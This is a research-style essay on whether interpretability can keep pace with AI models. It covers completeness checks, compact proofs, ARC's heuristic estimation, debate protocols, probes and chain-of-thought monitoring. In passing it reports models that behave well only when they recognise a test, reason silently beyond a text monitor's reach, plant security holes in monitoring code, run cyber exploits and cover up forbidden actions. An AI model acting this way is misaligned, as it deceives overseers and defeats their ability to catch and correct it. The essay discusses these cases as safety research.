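A truth check tests whether each statement about a part is true. The investigator sets up some positions where the king is exposed and others where it is safe, and records when the neuron fires. A sufficiency check tests whether the parts account for the behaviour. The investigator leaves the two neurons alone, gives the other neurons the values they take in different positions, and sees whether the program still gives up its queen. A completeness check tests whether the explanation leaves out anything important, such as another neuron that makes the program throw away its queen whenever the rooks are in some unusual arrangement.

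A finite experiment can test whether the description is true well enough for most purposes. The investigator has to be able to recognise an exposed king but doesn't have to play chess well. If the neuron behaves as described in 300 positions drawn at random from a collection, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident that the description is wrong on less than 1 per cent of it.

For one move, the other two checks are also finite, since the investigator can alter everything the explanation leaves out and run the program again. But anyone relying on the program needs to know what it will do in games that nobody has played, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. The investigator can refute a claim that the explanation is complete by finding one position where it fails, but can't feasibly test enough positions to prove the claim. Adolfi and colleagues' results on circuits follow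 the same pattern.

An explanation can describe every neuron and still be incomplete in this sense. It may miss something important, such as a rare second mode or an effect that appears only when two neurons fire together.

### The simulation problem

Automated scores for explanations usually depend on prediction. A checker reads the explanation and predicts what the network will do, and the score reflects how accurate those predictions are. This works for an explanation such as "this neuron fires on 'Colorado'", but not for one such as "the program plays the move that leaves it with the strongest position". The second explanation may be true, but a club player who reads it still can't predict the move, and anyone who could would already be as strong as the program. When the prediction fails, nobody can tell whether the explanation was false or the checker was too weak.

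The problem disappears if the explanation gives the checker the skill they lack. A child who can't multiply 4,871 by 9,306 in their head can do it on paper using long multiplication and compare each line with a machine's intermediate results. The equivalent for the chess program is a procedure that a weak player could follow to reach the same move. If the program's strength comes from a few principles and a lot of search, the procedure might be short, though a computer would have to carry it out. But if it comes from millions of small weights, a procedure that reproduces it may be about as long as the network.

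A stronger checker creates a different problem. An AI system that plays as well as the program may predict the sacrifice after reading any explanation, because it would have found the move anyway. Its score is informative only when compared with its score without the explanation. The CHIVE experiments made that comparison, and the interpretability tools they tested did not raise the score.

Tigges and colleagues avoid most of this in their repair test, where the judge simulates one neuron at a time and the model runs the rest. The model still supplies the superhuman skill, and the judge only has to detect, for example, when the black king is exposed.

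That reply works for parts with simple descriptions, which may be the great majority, but it fails for parts whose descriptions take skill to apply. For example, a neuron in a late layer of the chess program might fire when White is winning. A judge who can't tell who is winning can't predict when that neuron will fire, even from an accurate description.

The repair test also leaves the neighbouring neurons intact, so fifty simulations might each succeed alone but fail when run together. Each might succeed because the other forty-nine neurons are real, or because backup parts compensate for its mistakes. A stricter test would replace every described part with its simulation at once. This would check whether the descriptions are sufficient as well as true, though only on the tested inputs.

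Winer considers a plan to show that a model isn't deceptive by inspecting its neurons one by one, on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive. He calls the plan "extremely bad" because deception would come from the way the parts interact, which testing neurons separately can't rule out. He wants a decomposition whose pieces are harmless individually and can't combine to produce a bad outcome.

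### What small error rates do

An explanation of a large model will probably consist of many short descriptions, most of them right. How much the errors matter depends on what someone does with the descriptions.

The false-alarm problem with Goodfire's judge gets worse the more rarely a neuron fires. With the same 5 per cent error rates and a neuron that fires on one passage in 10,000, a million passages give these counts:

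| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge predicts firing | 95 | 49,995 |
| Judge predicts silence | 5 | 949,905 |

The judge predicts firing 50,090 times and is right 95 times, or about 0.2 per cent. For half of its firing predictions to be right, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence requires testing the judge on about 30,000 passages where the neuron is silent, without a single false alarm. A person who reads one passage a minute would need 500 hours for this one neuron. An AI judge would be much faster, but someone would then have to check it.

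An investigator with the weights can read the neuron's activation directly instead of predicting it. The false alarms matter when someone uses the description to reason about text that nobody has run through the model, and any claim about all inputs involves such reasoning.

Explaining a whole computation means combining descriptions of its parts. Suppose a circuit has 50 parts and each description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If each description has a 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 22 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each description would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of being right.

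Independence is a strong assumption, because the same agent usually writes all the descriptions and one misunderstanding can make many of them wrong. Errors then cluster, so more circuits have none. In the extreme case, all 50 descriptions are either right or wrong together, and the whole set is right 90 per cent of the time. But the average number of wrong descriptions per circuit is still five, and mistakes that fit together are more convincing than unrelated ones.

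Real errors may also do less harm than the calculation suggests. A description can be slightly too broad, or be wrong about a part that contributes almost nothing, without misleading anyone about the circuit. But errors may be more harmful if they fall on the parts that carry out the most unusual steps, which are probably the hardest to describe. Even with fifty true descriptions, someone still has to show that the parts together are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

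### Proofs built from a mechanism

A mathematical proof can cover every input without testing each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs about the networks' accuracy. They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

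The mechanism is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. A proof consists of a program that calculates a number *b* from the model's weights, and a general argument that *b* cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the mechanism to skip most of that work, and assume that anything unexplained does whatever would hurt accuracy most.

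| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for bounding sums more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |

A partial explanation cut the work needed for a proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The full explanation cut the work by another factor of 16, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70 per cent, even though the models are almost never wrong. The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy measures what the explanation misses. For several kinds of proof, models that fitted the explanation more closely got higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore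 presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it.

This answers the completeness problem because the guarantee already allows for the worst that the omitted parts could do. Allowing for the worst case is also why the method has trouble with larger models. If 50 unexplained errors each add or subtract 1 at random, the total is typically about 7 in either direction, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 50. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated each of several matrices that the head multiplies together. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

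The transformers in the earlier proofs had no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for an MLP layer in a small modular-addition model. Previous work had described what that layer computes but not how. Hadad and colleagues, whose proofs cover small regions around an image, can also certify that a circuit still agrees with the full model when the values patched into the rest of the network vary continuously. None of these results comes close to covering a language model. A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has defined "does not deceive its users" as clearly as "picks the largest number".

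### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to bound every interaction between the parts, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the proportion we would expect if the digits were random.

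ARC's alternative, the heuristic explanation, gives a best guess that assumes no hidden structure and is revised whenever someone points out structure that matters. For the transformers that pick the largest number, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But these estimates, unlike a proved lower bound, can be higher than the true accuracy.

The method also depends on which structure is pointed out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which introduced the idea, gives examples in which cherry-picked arguments keep the estimate from settling on a reasonable value. An AI system could make a model look safe by pointing out only the reassuring structure. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, because if it can predict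 that its estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised it. But the paper finds barriers to building an accurate estimator for two test problems.

ARC scores heuristic explanations with surprise accounting, which adds two costs in bits, where one bit is as surprising as a correct guess about a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

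ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise. An observer might then notice that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise, for a total of 107. The observer might also notice that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Since "A or not A" is always true, no surprise is left, and the whole explanation takes 23 bits. Any remaining surprise is a sign that the explanation is missing something, but it doesn't show what is missing.

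People could follow that example, but according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a large network may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for instance, the probability of a catastrophic output. No person has to predict what the model will do, so the simulation problem doesn't arise.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The estimator is not allowed to treat untested inputs as similar to tested ones. If the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, but the explanation gives no structural reason for this,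 the estimator may count only those 100 cases.

Such an explanation is hard to check because it could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore wants to test the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well on average as sampling does in the same computing time.

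ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation, though. A program would write the explanation during the model's training, and it might detect facts that it can't prove briefly, such as that training had tried a huge number of random weights and kept an exceptionally unlucky set. Verification would multiply the computing time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't think is feasible. People would have to trust the program that writes the explanations instead of checking the explanations themselves.

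Checking a model may require watching its training. Winer says most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished network wouldn't reveal its mechanism. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble weights, but someone making a safety case for a model that might resist inspection can't assume its weights are unscrambled.

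*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes ARC's best result so far, an algorithm that estimates the average output of an untrained, randomly initialised network without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated some probabilities to within 30 per cent when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. The algorithm ignores the kind of structure that training creates, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks. Earlier, less ambitious work did use trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, reports that methods that use the internals of small transformers beat naive sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur.

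The conjecture is bold. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which reports the result, notes that if the conjecture is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of different strategies.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) describes one of these tasks, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a model with 432 remains unexplained despite substantial effort. The standard is much stricter than a readable label for each neuron, since the explanation has to yield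 an estimate of the model's loss at least as accurate as sampling would give with the same amount of computation. Nobody is close to explaining a language model to that standard.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. If finding explanations is much harder than finding phenomena, premise 4 could hold for any explanation that people are given and still be of little use, because nobody would have the resources to produce the explanation.

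Completeness is a problem for ARC too. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation must reliably cover a model's scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting space on the countless other details that don't affect it either. Someone who had since rejoined ARC replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier.

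### Two AI systems and a judge

People might not need to check a whole explanation if another AI system has a reason to look for its flaws. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one system defends a claim and another attacks it. They break the claim into smaller and smaller pieces until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

This suits interpretability well. If the critic objects that a neuron described as "exposed king" also fires on an unusual arrangement of rooks, the judge can set up that arrangement and check. Omissions are hard to rule out, but if the critic can find one, anyone can test it. Experiments on other subjects are mildly encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.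 Many of the errors that human advisers caused came from hiding the relevant evidence.

The critic may be unable to find the flaw even if it knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which could take impractically long. The honest debater can't point to a mistake, so the judge sees an argument that has survived every challenge.

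An explanation of a network could work the same way. A system might describe 50 parts of the network and claim that each is harmless. The critic may have good statistical evidence that the network misbehaves but not know which description is wrong.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The other debater must choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. Suppose one of 50 sub-claims is false, neither system can tell which, and the critic gives each a 2 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the dishonest debater picks is probably true, in which case the critic's estimate is off by only two percentage points and the dishonest debater gains almost nothing.

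Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can match its opponent on average using comparable computation. "Comparable" here means within a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so each step must have few sub-claims. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

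To win, an honest argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its sub-claims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, build a simpler protocol around stability. The defender breaks a claim into sub-claims. The critic then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to examine further.

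Suppose the claim is that most published papers support some statistical method, and the defender says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are misdescribed. A critic who picks at random among the supposedly supportive two-thirds will hit a misdescribed paper with probability

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

The critic does not need to know where the flaw is. But if the defender says that 50 papers out of 99 are supportive, a single mistake overturns the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, the defender loses if the argument depends on every one of so many claims being right.

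The two-thirds argument has a sensitivity of 4, the inverse of that probability. With *d* levels of sub-claims and a sensitivity of *ρ* at each, the critic's chance of reaching a flaw is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions will very probably find a flaw. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements with 99 sub-claims at each step. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, not just on average. They show that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions.

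A circuit explanation that fails if any one of its 50 descriptions is wrong has a sensitivity of 50, the same as the argument from 50 papers out of 99. Debate can't certify such an explanation with only a little checking, and the 0.90⁵⁰ calculation shows why it shouldn't. Debate would do much better with an explanation that still holds when a few descriptions are wrong. Explanations of what a model can do might often tolerate such errors, because networks contain a good deal of redundancy. Many safety claims don't tolerate them, such as "No part of this network does anything dangerous", which is false if a single part does, so its sensitivity grows with the number of parts.

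Debate also ends with a person judging one small sub-claim. They may be unable to judge it if it is about an alien concept, but they can still run an experiment if it is about when a neuron fires.

### Scoring an explanation by what it helps with

Another option is to measure whether an explanation is useful and ignore its content. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a contest in which AI agents invent interpretability methods. Each method first processes the model before receiving any questions. A second agent then works on tasks that the inventor has never seen, once with the method's results and once without. The method earns points for improving the agent's answers and for saving computation.

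The tasks are questions about the model's behaviour whose answers take a lot of work to find but can be established by brute force. An agent might have to estimate how much the best possible prompt would raise the model's score on a test, or predict whether a trick that gets past the model's refusals on some requests will work on others. The post's guess is that about 25 such tasks would be enough. Tuning a method to one task would gain little, because methods are scored on unfamiliar tasks.

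This avoids having to define a good explanation, and a method can't score well just by sounding right. CHIVE is a small test of the same kind, and the tools' failure on it suggests that current methods would score poorly. The post gives a 15 per cent chance that, when this kind of automated research first succeeds, methods that don't use the model's internals will beat interpretability on every task.

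The proposal rules out using an AI model as the judge, because agents optimised against one would learn the judge's biases instead of how the network works. That excludes many of the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether some unusual context would make the model behave badly, because recognising bad behaviour usually takes a judge. The tasks also have to resemble the explanation's eventual use. An explanation that helps an agent get the best performance out of a model might also help to tell deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure. But if a model is scheming towards a goal that plays out over ten times as much text as any task contained, there is no clear reason to expect the winning explanation to cover that scheming.

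## How much understanding safety needs

Whether interpretability has kept pace with a model depends on how much people need it to tell them before they will trust the model. They might need a near-complete account, which would explain almost everything the model does. They might instead need a reliable test, which would seldom miss a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, even if most of the model remained unexplained. Or they might need only added evidence, which would tell them something they wouldn't have learned by watching the model's behaviour.

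### A near-complete account

People who want guarantees of safety need a nearly complete understanding of the model. If researchers knew what every part did and how the parts combined, they could rule out a hidden plan instead of just failing to find one. This was the earlier aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still defends it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of the model's concepts. It had also traced a few circuits by hand, such as one that links "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but expected a model to contain millions.

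If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers may not need a separate dictionary of features. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) takes Cammarata's results to mean that understanding a whole network could be far more tractable than people assumed. That understanding may still be a long way off, since the Alignment Research Center can't yet fully explain some networks with only a few hundred parameters.

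It's also unclear how complete the account would have to be. Nanda has asked whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough. If a model has a billion features, an account of 99.9 per cent of them leaves out a million, which could easily include a mechanism that matters. One reply is to build a new model from only the 99.9 per cent that people understand, which would discard anything dangerous in the rest. Nanda disagrees under researchers' current standard of understanding, because a feature's exact strength might carry information that its label leaves out. He might agree under a stricter standard, but he would still worry that a very long list of rules that each make sense could combine into something nobody expected.

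Nanda once hoped for this kind of understanding. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post, quotes him as saying in a 2025 interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

### A reliable test for dangerous properties

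Amodei's proposal is closer to the roadworthiness test. He wants a "brain scan" for leading models that would have a high probability of finding problems such as lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because training shapes a model's mechanisms without anyone designing them, and so could produce a model that deceives people. Such a model's answers couldn't be trusted to reveal the deception, and he compares relying on them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers therefore need to look inside models, and they may not have long. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of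 how such systems work.

He was also optimistic about the science, and would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He calls it a race because those dates fall after 2027. Anthropic set itself a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

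His best evidence was an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and interpretability tools helped some of them. The exercise didn't show that the teams needed the tools, or how often they would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

Nanda replied to Amodei's essay soon after it came out. He had once accepted a common argument that a deceptive model can fake its answers easily but its internal processing much less easily, so people should look to its internals for reliable evidence. He now thinks this is unfair to behavioural tests, because people who make the argument reject those tests as unreliable without asking whether interpretability is any better.

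His first doubt is that the methods make errors. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a model's activations only approximately, and whatever it loses might be important. The errors would matter less if researchers could measure them, but there is no ground truth to measure them against, because nobody has a list of what a model is really computing. Even a good method has trouble showing that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception is evidence that the model deceives, but a researcher who finds nothing can't tell whether the mechanism doesn't exist or the search missed it. These problems arise even if the model isn't trying to hide anything, and they would be harder if it were.

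Planted flaws are a partial substitute for ground truth, because researchers know what they planted. Nanda tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses no more than one flaw in a thousand, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 different flaws and find every one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Even then, they would only know how well the test finds planted flaws, and a flaw that arose by itself in training might look quite different inside the model.

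Nanda wants interpretability to be one layer of protection among several. Another model can check a model's written reasoning. Investigators can also put the same question to many copies of a model that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or give it a fake opportunity to misbehave. All of these methods can fail, but one that reads activations will tend to fail for different reasons, so it may catch something the others miss.

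A good objection to treating the layers as interchangeable is that behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same answers on every test anyone runs, while looking inside the models might. That makes interpretability necessary in some cases, but it doesn't make it reliable, and Nanda's argument is about reliability.

Nanda and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. A test that found 80 per cent of a model's problems would meet Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting "most" of them, but it would be nowhere near good enough to certify a superhuman model as safe. Nanda also makes an exception to his pessimism for a world in which huge numbers of AIs do interpretability research. He finds that world so strange that he doesn't think he can predict what they would achieve. This exception is premise 3 on a very large scale, so his pessimism is mostly about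 what human researchers can do.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had turned this view into a research policy called "pragmatic interpretability" by December 2025. The policy requires only added evidence. A project starts from a problem that matters for safety and a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that problem on today's models. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing something new only after these have failed. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task.

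Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it. The developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because scheming calls for a much more drastic response than the bug fix that would do for a confused model. To find out, they need evidence about this one incident, not proof that the model would never scheme. The DeepMind team thinks interpretability is bad at supporting claims that a model would never scheme, since its methods are better at giving insights than at being complete or precise.

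Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may behave well only because it realises it is in a test, in which case testers learn little from its good behaviour. Researchers can respond by steering the model, shifting its activations to weaken the idea that it is in a test, and then checking whether it behaves worse. They don't have to understand the rest of the model for this to be useful.

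The team also favours probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something, such as deception, in a model's activations. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. A company could use probes to check everything a model does and send only the suspicious cases to slower, more expensive investigators.

Providing added evidence is by far the easiest standard to meet, and interpretability already meets it in some cases. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to find cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. They then confirmed the cases with other methods. But using an interpretability tool doesn't guarantee added evidence. In the CHIVE experiments, activation-reading tools added nothing beyond the transcript.

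Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will prevent some discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability carries burdens that behavioural methods don't, and that if both compete on the same benchmarks, the work that survives will be "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". On this view, a field can't pursue both understanding and benchmark scores, because researchers will end up prioritising the scores.

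A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post goes further and suggests that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world, especially before he had the theory. He might never have developed the theory if he had considered only plans he expected to work within ten years.

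This is a fair argument for keeping some people on the ambitious goal. Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions came from researchers who wanted to understand whole networks, and the pragmatists now use both. It's a weaker argument for relying on that goal. For every Newton there were many people whose curiosity led nowhere. Nobody needed the laws of motion by a particular date, but if Amodei is even roughly right about when very powerful systems will arrive, people need a way to detect dangerous models by then. How best to divide the effort depends a good deal on how soon one expects those systems.

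### When models stop writing down their reasoning

How much interpretability adds also depends on how much people can learn without it. For the past few years, they have learned a lot from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "unique opportunity" for safety, because the reasoning is in ordinary language and a monitor can search it for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

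The opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning depends on the model needing to write it down. A person can add two small numbers in their head but needs paper for long division, and anyone who finds the paper can see how they did it. Similarly, if a model can plan something harmful only by writing out the steps, a monitor has a chance of seeing the plan. A monitor will see fewer such plans if the model can do more without writing.

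The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and other evidence in *Loss of Oversight*, and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track in new models are indeed weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

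One of those properties is models' need to write out their reasoning, but frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not need written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. Solving mathematics silently is not misbehaviour, but the same ability would let a model work out other things silently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as increasingly critical because developers can't yet guarantee that models will behave as intended.

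If a model does more of its reasoning silently, reading its internals becomes more valuable even if the tools don't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text catches 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and a tool that reads its activations catches half of the rest. The tool adds 5, for a total of 95. If the model then reasons more silently and the text monitor catches only 60, the same tool adds 20, but the total falls to 80. So interpretability can look more successful, measured by how much it adds to the text monitor, while oversight as a whole gets worse.

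Lindsey gives this as a reason for the change in priorities at Anthropic. He cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He wants researchers to evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, as well as improve them.

His other main reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An investigation often depends on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore concentrating on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic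 research on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations.

Tools for reading silent reasoning are improving. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is meant to list the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it would ideally show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes to an activation affect the model's later processing, and average the results over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy results, which corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and learns which clusters to ignore. This version found models' intermediate steps more reliably. They present this as an early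 result, and identifying a single step like "Texas" is much easier than following 40 minutes' worth of silent mathematics.

### Explanations that arrive too late

To keep pace, an interpretability method must work on a model by the time the company decides whether to release it, because that decision can use only the tools available then. The natural language autoencoder was on time for Claude Opus 4.6, because it contributed to the audit before release. OpenAI's 2023 neuron explanations were four years late for GPT-2 XL, and the delay was acceptable only because the model was harmless.

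Testers may also have little time to use a method. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If an investigation takes two months and testers have the model for two weeks, they can't finish it. Speed is therefore a much better reason than convenience for automating interpretability, provided people can trust the results.

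Amodei's dates show how large the gap could be. He hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use some of it to let interpretability catch up. But if very powerful systems arrive in 2027, even using a full two-year lead would give interpretability only until 2029, and the earliest date he gives for a reliable scan is 2030. The scan would be ready in time only if interpretability advances faster, or powerful AI more slowly, than he forecast. The more modest goal has an earlier deadline of 2027. Some of the work that Lindsey describes should help immediately, but he expects the rest to take between 6 and 18 months, so the slower projects may not be ready until the middle of 2028.

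If researchers take months to find out why a model misbehaved, they can't undo the damage, but they may be able to prevent similar damage from the next model, depending on how much the two models have in common. They will usually have to refit their tools to the new model, for example by training another sparse autoencoder.

Models that keep learning after release would make this harder, because an accurate description of a model might go out of date within a day. Nanda isn't very worried. He expects interpretability tools to break only if the extra training uses a sizeable fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, and a company that can afford that should also be able to afford to update its tools regularly.
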